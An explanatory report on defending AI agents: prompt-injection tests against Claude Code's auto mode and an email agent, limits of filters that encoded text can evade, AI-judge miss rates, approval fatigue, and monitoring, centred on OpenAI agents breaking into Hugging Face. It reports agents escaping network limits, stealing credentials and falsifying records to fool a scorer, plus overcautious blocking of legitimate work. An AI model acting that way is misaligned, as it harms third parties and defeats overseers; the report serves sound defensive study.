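Events in August 2026 showed that a perfect test score doesn't rule out successful attacks. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in its auto mode, where an AI judge handles most approvals, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Less than three weeks after Anthropic announced this, according to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, since the model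 never obeyed an outsider's instructions, though the distinction probably matters little to a user whose computer is hijacked. The two results can both be right, because the 720 attempts tested one collection of attacks and Rehberger looked for one outside it.

Schneier concluded from the Opus 5 results that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". OpenAI had also conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

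### Six thousand failed emails

In February 2026, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, told it to keep the contents of one file secret and invited readers of the website Hacker News to make it leak them. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions. Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that after three days the agent had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 people and had not leaked the secret. Willison (2026) reported a final total of 6,000 failed attempts. The experiment cost $500 in model use and led to a temporary suspension by Google, triggered by the volume of mail.

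This is evidence that casual attacks on a good model now usually fail. The attacks came from many inventive people who were independent of the model's developer, and a weak defence would be unlikely to have withstood them.

The experiment didn't closely simulate a determined attacker, however. Most people sent a single message, and the agent didn't answer all of them, so few senders could learn from a failure and adapt. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 rounds of correspondence would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once.

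The number of emails also gave the agent a warning that it wouldn't get in ordinary use, when a single malicious message might arrive among a week's bills and invitations. After about 500 emails, the agent wrote in its stored memory that the volume suggested a security exercise.

More importantly, the challenge counted only missed attacks. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails because they looked like more prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant that ignores its mail is very hard to trick, but it also won't do the legitimate tasks that arrive by email. The experiment included no such tasks, so nobody can calculate a false-block rate or tell how much of the agent's success came from recognising attacks rather than refusing almost everything.

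Willison was impressed but advised against relying on such a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attempt might succeed even though 6,000 had failed.

### Limits in principle

None of these results rules out a future filter good enough to stop every attack. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that a filter could not do this if it works by judging what a text means.

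First, a text may contain a computer program, and a filter would have to work out what the program does. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The researchers admit that his theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. But it helps explain why virus scanners are still imperfect after decades of work.

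Their second argument has no such gap. Suppose a user and a model agree on a code. A forbidden text is just as harmful when it is written in the code, since the user can translate it back. Now take any text *a* that the filter permits and any text *b* that it forbids. One possible code simply swaps the two, so that *a* stands for *b*. If the filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind, it can't tell whether *a* is innocent or is *b* in disguise. A filter that has to catch every disguised version of *b* must therefore block *a* as well, and the same goes for every other text it permits. If *P* is the set of permitted texts and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length *n*, only two options remain:

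*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ

The filter must block everything or allow everything.

Third, a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect what the pieces are for.

A later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about filters that need only a practical amount of computing. It constructs language models for which no such filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and argues that the same difficulty can arise with outputs. This proves that such models can exist, but not that the models people use today are among them.

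These arguments rule out a filter that never misses and still lets useful text through, but they don't establish how often a filter has to miss. A filter that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with the proof and more than good enough for most operators.

The code argument also assumes that the model can follow any code perfectly, but real models do worse when they have to disguise their work. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74%. Its score fell to 49% with one technique for evading filters and 32% with another. Losses this large matter to an attacker who needs accurate answers. But since the two techniques differed so much, others may reduce accuracy less, and models that can run programs can apply a code without mistakes.

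The argument covers only filters that check the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict impossibility no longer holds if the filter also checks the user's prompt, where the code would normally appear. They didn't consider filters that use a model's internal computations. Anthropic's second-generation system uses both the prompt and the internal computations. The third argument still applies to it, because someone could spread a request over many conversations, but this takes more skill because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together.

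The theoretical limits of filters hardly matter for accidents. If an assistant attaches the wrong file, the contents are unlikely to be disguised, so a filter that recognises account numbers will probably catch any in the file. But a thief who controls the assistant could have it send the same numbers in a form the filter doesn't recognise. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with controls on who can access which data and tools. If the assistant can email only approved recipients, the thief can't receive the numbers by email, however they are encoded.

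## Is an AI judge safer than a person who approves each action?

Approval prompts leave each decision to a person instead of a filter or an AI judge, both of which make many mistakes. But people who see dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic gave this as its reason for replacing most of Claude Code's prompts with the AI judge in auto mode, which it released in March 2026 and made the default five months later. Auto mode has more published evidence behind it than most controls on agents, though Anthropic produced or paid for most of that evidence.

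### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the model proposes a command that deletes old files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness works through three steps and stops at the first one that applies:

1. It checks fixed rules written by the developer or the developer's company. A deny rule blocks the command, an allow rule normally lets it run, and an ask rule brings up an approval prompt.
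2. It approves actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, with exceptions for some protected files.
3. It sends almost everything else to the judge, including most commands and web requests.

In auto mode, the harness ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the judge. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

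Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge works in two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no in a single token and is told to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the model reviews the case again, reasoning in writing before it gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut the share of safe actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed in one test set from 6.6% to 17%.

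The judge's rules are written in plain English. More than 20 of them describe actions to block, such as sending private data outside the company or overwriting the history of shared code. A user can lift most of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. Asking the agent to clean up a project, for example, doesn't authorise it to overwrite shared history.

### What the judge doesn't see

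The judge receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations and most tool results.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the judge because the agent can generate a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user has already approved the action. It withholds tool results because they are the main route for prompt injection. If a hostile web page gets the agent to try to upload a password file, the judge receives the proposed upload but not the page. This partly answers critics who worry that text that misleads the agent will also mislead the judge. A separate filter scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

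Anthropic also tried changing what the judge could read. When it could read the explanations and tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. When it could read only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

However, the judge sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since made the harness supply some of these missing facts. For example, before a command that might discard unsaved work, the harness checks for such work and gives the judge the result.

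### The case against approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates fit grith's comparison with cookie banners, but they don't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, because most were probably for safe commands that a careful user would also approve.

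Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, so they were willing to refuse when the question seemed important, though they may have rejected some plans for reasons unrelated to safety. About 62% of users had at some point used a mode that skips the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

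The strongest evidence is a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

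Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the tester's decision to auto mode would therefore have stopped only six more commands, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate didn't change with session length. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, though those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

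People probably do better at work than they did in the study. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The study also measured only one kind of error, so it doesn't show how many safe commands the testers or auto mode would have blocked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

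### Why the miss rates differ so much

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A month later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published the first independent test, with much worse results:

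| Test | Harmful actions | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary tool calls | None | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real cases of going too far | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
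| Ji and colleagues, only actions the judge checked | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance work, such as deleting old files from online storage, cancelling computing jobs and restarting services. For each request, they fixed in advance exactly what the agent was allowed to change and added similar items that it had to leave alone. One request was to cancel the user's stale job for ticket 4812, where the agent was allowed to cancel "job-dev-4812-a" but not "job-dev-4812-s". The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

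Almost half of those misses (51 of 115) never reached the judge. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file where the test environment kept its records. Auto mode automatically approves edits inside the project folder because developers can normally review and undo them with version control, software that stores earlier versions of files. That works well for source code, but if a file controls a live system, an edit may do damage before anyone reviews it. A better judge wouldn't fix this failure of complete mediation.

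The judge also missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that it did check. Ji and colleagues had, in effect, tested auto mode on the kind of case it handles worst. The judge couldn't read the lists of jobs and owners that the agent had looked up, so it often had little basis for telling an authorised job from an unauthorised one. A leak of passwords to an unknown website is much easier to recognise from the command alone. Anthropic found a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

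They warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they set out to create ambiguity while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. Neither figure gives the miss rate for a typical user. Anthropic's figure is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. Its sample also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

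The independent test has limits too. It used simulated tools and a single agent model, and auto mode has changed since the April version. One of the four kinds of task, deleting stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would have been 64%. Another model, Claude Opus, decided which actions had gone too far, though a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no permission checks. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Auto mode helped most with service restarts, where it stopped some unauthorised ones but also blocked many legitimate ones. The researchers didn't test human reviewers, who might also have confused two jobs with nearly identical names, though a user who knew which jobs were theirs would have had an advantage over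 the judge.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the judge, mainly by giving the judge more information about the code and where the agent was sending it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this is weaker evidence than the result on unseen attacks because it includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the judge.

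### What 720 failed attacks can establish

None of the 720 attacks in Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, which is the most impressive result in the August announcement. If these had been 720 independent trials, the statistical rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

But the runs weren't independent, because the company had run each of 72 scenarios ten times. An attack that fails once is likely to fail again in the same scenario. If every scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 independent runs, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

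The result is also weak evidence of how well the judge works. With no permission checks, the same Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks on average, which is about two successes in 2,160 if the average covers all three models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop. A similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had a larger share of attacks to stop, and it reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

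Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer models, so the test included no attacker who adapted to them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) said he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

In a few runs of the attack that Rehberger reported later that month, the judge even blocked the agent from stopping the malicious program. Willison agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

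### Does Anthropic call it a security boundary?

In computer security, a security boundary is a barrier that its maker promises will hold, so any way through it counts as a flaw to be fixed. Anthropic's documentation makes no such promise for auto mode as a whole. It warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it to replace review of sensitive operations. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature in March, still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment. In May, Anthropic added that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

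Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report of the August attack without treating the attack as a breach of a security guarantee. He says the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. In this view, the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with limits on network access.

Anthropic does use the phrase "security boundaries" in one part of its configuration guide, for rules that the judge should enforce whatever the user says. But these rules are also plain-English text that a model has to interpret and can misapply. In the same guide, Anthropic recommends a deny rule for actions that must never run. The harness applies that rule before it consults the judge. An instruction given in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker than either kind of rule, because the judge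 can lose it when the harness shortens a long conversation.

Anthropic makes much firmer claims about its sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that the operating system enforces the limits on files and network access for every command. Anthropic has also claimed that the sandbox ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but the isolation any sandbox provides depends on what the user allows inside it.

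Anthropic's staff have sometimes sounded more confident than its documentation. Willison quotes Cat Wu as saying, shortly before the August announcement, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's name for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. A user who heard only these remarks could easily get the false confidence that critics complain about.

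### Better than a tired human

The evidence favors auto mode over prompts that users approve by reflex. Willison accepts this but notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. Even a judge that misses many dangerous actions is an improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off every check, as long as it doesn't encourage them to give the agent riskier work.

That last condition matters because auto mode is meant to let agents work for longer without supervision, which gives them more chances to do harm. Anthropic reports that users on its business plans who adopted it submitted about 25% more proposed code changes. In the controlled study, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to do the same total harm. A 25% increase in work is far smaller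 than that, but the calculation assumes that the study's miss rates hold in ordinary use. With miss rates like those in Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode's advantage could be far smaller.

The comparison also leaves out people who review carefully. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The controlled study gives some reason to doubt that they will review them well. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. Showing people fewer prompts may therefore not be enough, and they may also need to understand the command and have something to lose if it goes wrong.

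A company can keep a person involved without bringing back all the prompts by writing an ask rule for a few serious actions, such as publishing code, and leaving routine commands to the judge. Anthropic warns that such a rule matches only commands written in the expected form, so the company would also need a control where the code is published. Nobody has tested whether people who see only a handful of serious prompts a week would catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

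## Does live monitoring catch harm in time?

A monitor lets the agent keep working and alerts someone only when something looks wrong, whereas an approval prompt stops the agent until a person answers. Monitoring spares people most of those interruptions, but harm can happen before anyone responds. It therefore works best against harm that builds up over hours, and it works only if someone acts on the alert. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring had raised two alerts about agents in the same kind of test. Staff let the tests continue after the first alert and restarted them two days after the second.

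### From event to shutdown

A monitor can use four kinds of evidence. The model's input and output text contains the user's requests and the program's answers. Tool calls contain the proposed actions, with names and amounts. Network traffic shows which machines the program contacts, including contacts that bypass the harness. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, so a plan may appear there first.

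Live monitoring takes four steps to stop a run. A sensor records an event, software scores it and raises an alert, a person reads the alert and decides what to do, and someone stops the run. If the harm is complete before the run stops, the monitor has detected it but not prevented it.

Suppose the monitor on the email assistant raises an alert after twenty payments in a minute, and a gate limits each payment to $200. The assistant could have sent up to $4,000 by the time of the alert. If a person takes ten minutes to read the alert and stop the run, the assistant could make another 200 payments, worth up to $40,000. An automatic stop would hold the loss at $4,000, but it would also interrupt the user at every false alarm. Neither kind of stop would help if the assistant emailed the user's tax records to a thief, because that takes one action and about a second.

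Stopping an agent can be slow even after someone has decided to do it. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for supervising agents, says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that companies need a way to shut down one agent without shutting down everything connected to it. He compares shutting down everything to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. An operator who can stop an agent only by stopping the whole business will probably hesitate.

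### Nine true alerts among four thousand

Most actions are harmless, and this makes alerts hard to use. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor raises an alert for 90% of the harmful actions and for 0.4% of the harmless ones. That second figure isn't pessimistic, since it equals the false-block rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on its employees' ordinary tool calls. Each day the analysts receive:

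true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts: 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

Only about one alert in 445 is real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 334 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 40 people.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy means judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare what it detects is. Axelsson imagined a computer system that produces a million records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that catches every attack can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alerts are to be real.

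A second review stage reduces the workload a great deal. When Anthropic added one to auto mode, it cleared about 95% of the safe actions that the first stage had wrongly blocked, and kept about 89% of the correct blocks in one test set. The middle row of this table applies those rates to the company's alerts:

| Monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
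|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9 | 4,000 | 0.2% | 334 hours |
| One stage plus a second review | 8 | 190 | 4% | 16 hours |
| One stage with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless actions | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

Two or three people could handle the alerts in the middle row, but the company would miss two harmful actions a day instead of one, and each alert would take slightly longer to reach a person. The middle row is probably too optimistic. Auto mode's first stage is deliberately oversensitive, so many of its false alerts are easy to clear. The 4,000 false alerts here come from a monitor that has already passed 99.6% of harmless actions, so they are likely to look more suspicious.

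Measuring monitoring by single actions also understates how well it works against a long attack. An intruder may need thousands of actions, and the monitor has to catch only one of the early ones. If it caught 10% of harmful actions, each independently, the chance of missing all of the first 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A monitor can also score a whole sequence of actions, which helps with the combinations of harmless-looking steps that worry Ewing. OpenAI used this kind of monitoring when it restored the use of a long-horizon model, one that works on a task for a long time. An unauthorised payment, by contrast, may take only one action, so the monitor gets only one chance to catch it.

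### What OpenAI noticed before the intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find and use flaws in software. OpenAI switched off the usual misuse filters and gave the agents no direct internet access. But the agents could use a shared internal service for downloading software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, copied private code and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

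As OpenAI recounts in its technical report of August 2026, the company had several chances to notice:

| Date (2026) | What monitoring or staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | It reports no intervention at this point |
| 27 June | An alert about an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
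| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had crashed the package service, which agents had taken over | It took the service offline, rebuilt it, and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | News of the intrusion, which Hugging Face had announced the day before | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
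| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | It told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI identified its agents nine days after they first took secrets from Hugging Face, and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI might have taken longer without a coincidence. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack.

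This failure came at the third step, when someone had to decide what the alert meant. One likely reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test, though it would have been alarming from an email assistant. The base-rate problem doesn't explain the failure, because the alerts of 27 June and 5 July were real, people investigated them, and the first investigation correctly identified the test responsible.

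Information also didn't reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand its significance in early July. They repaired the service that the agents had broken into, but within days the agents found another way to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) identifies gaps in both governance and monitoring.

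Delay did further damage because some of this behaviour began during training. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, even by forbidden means. The research model behind most of the intrusion had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI later searched the records of one of the training runs, it found that the rate at which agents shared data without permission had risen sharply during the run. An alert that arrives a month late in such a run may come after the model has learned the behaviour.

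Events on 19 July give the clearest measurement of the last two steps. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. By 15:59, they had full control of a machine outside their own environment, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. Shutting down everything that used the research model's family took until 23 July, and OpenAI found one more version still running on 29 July. The monitor's alert was correct, but most of the harm in OpenAI's own systems that day came after it.

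### Who noticed first, and what the records revealed

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, though it couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system in which a language model separates security signals from routine noise. Several signals together pointed to a break-in. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

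Even so, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for more than two days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later account, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The last recorded action came on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

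The stored records were far more useful after the intrusion than the alerts were during it. Hugging Face had language models read a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It says that within hours it had a timeline, a list of the credentials involved and a way to separate real damage from decoys, work that would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the detailed reconstruction.

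Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but their safety filters wrongly blocked the attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the investigation on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. A company that plans to investigate attacks with AI should check beforehand whether its chosen model's filters allow this work.

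OpenAI also let outsiders examine its own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 records of agent runs, including the written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

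The agents' written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, which had only the agents' actions to go on, inferred that they had worked out that it might store the test's solutions and were trying to cheat (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but found that most had a different aim. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers. In their reasoning, they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. The attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about that scorer.

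The same assumption led agents to tamper with their own records. They looked for ways to make it seem that a run had carried out one command when it had carried out another, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the runs they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, so the two accounts may concern different records. Investigators could still work out what had happened, partly because the agents had discussed their methods openly in their reasoning and on the message board.

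The data used for the reconstruction lacked a small fraction of the activity. The rest was so extensive that the investigators had AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", do much of the reading. For both reasons, their totals are estimates. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report, though the investigators say they disclosed any cut that was important to their conclusions.

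### Reading the model's reasoning

A tool call may look ordinary to someone who doesn't know its purpose. If the email assistant opens an old message from the bank, it may be checking an account number or looking for a password. Its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, may show which before the assistant uses what it finds. The main argument for monitoring this reasoning is that it can provide an earlier warning and a better explanation than the action alone.

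OpenAI's records support this. Its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated scorer. Before the intrusion, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly where its staff used models for programming, not in research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

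That claim is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, made after the event, when the company knew what to look for. OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many other pages the team would have received that day. The team would also have had to act on the page, and the response of 27 June went wrong at that step.

OpenAI has changed its rules for that step and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who are paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

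Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and 26 minutes later they had posted working credentials for other agents to use. A one-hour response that began with that theft would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading. But the agents didn't run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, and they needed most of another 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Stopping every run by 05:38, an hour after the first theft, would have prevented nearly all of this later activity.

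The rule also reverses the burden of proof, so staff must now show that an alert is false before they let the activity continue. This would probably have stopped the run in June. But the rule can work only if false alarms are rare. A team that received 4,000 a day would have to pause its research constantly or start dismissing alerts without reading them, much as users do with approval prompts.

Written reasoning is also fragile evidence, because a model may leave out what matters and developers can accidentally make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Developers who want to use a model's reasoning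 as a warning therefore have to avoid training the model to make that reasoning look good.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may work less well on newer models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor this way. The company is meanwhile extending this monitoring to every workload in which a model uses tools. IT Brew reports that safety researchers also worry that future models might reason in something other than natural language. Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix sells monitoring software, told IT Brew that it is already often impossible to say why an agent did something.

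Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which runs safety evaluations, points out that the way a monitor interprets logs can become a vulnerability. If the monitor is a language model, text from an outsider in those logs may mislead it, as it might mislead an AI judge. Network records are cruder, but they don't depend on a model's account of its own actions. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from ordinary security monitoring of network and account activity. Operators therefore have good reason to keep such monitoring even when they can read a model's reasoning.

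### Four other cases

OpenAI responded faster in September 2026. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got around a limit on internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, but too late to prevent the breach. Still, it treated a small breach as a reason to stop, which it hadn't done in June.

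Monitoring has also caught people misusing a model. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had detected a group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. It attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. The attackers got Claude to carry out the work by posing as security testers and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after a few of the intrusions had succeeded.

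An accident at Meta had a similar result on a smaller scale. In March 2026, an internal agent exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Two hours is quick compared with OpenAI's nine days or the three days AISI took to notice its agents' behaviour. Whether it was quick enough depends on who opened the data in that time, because ending the exposure protected the data only from later readers.

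The fourth case is Google DeepMind. In June 2026 it published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, which write code and act on the company's systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". A plan isn't evidence that the monitoring works, but the warning matters because few companies have more money or engineers to spend on the problem.

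### Can ordinary companies do this?

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators and AI developers rely on monitoring that doesn't yet exist in any mature form. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 calls for monitoring agents' reasoning as well as their inputs and outputs. Tools that take actions, such as editing a file or moving money, rose from 27% of the tools agents were using in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These tools can cause harm immediately, which leaves a monitor less time to catch it.

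They give three reasons why monitoring is hard to expand. Storing a record of everything is expensive, and the records are often split among several companies that don't share them. AI systems that check activity as it happens need their own computing power. Someone must then review the alerts, and security teams already receive thousands a day, many of them false. A bank that uses agents to take on new customers would also need reviewers who know the subject, because they might have to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against an applicant.

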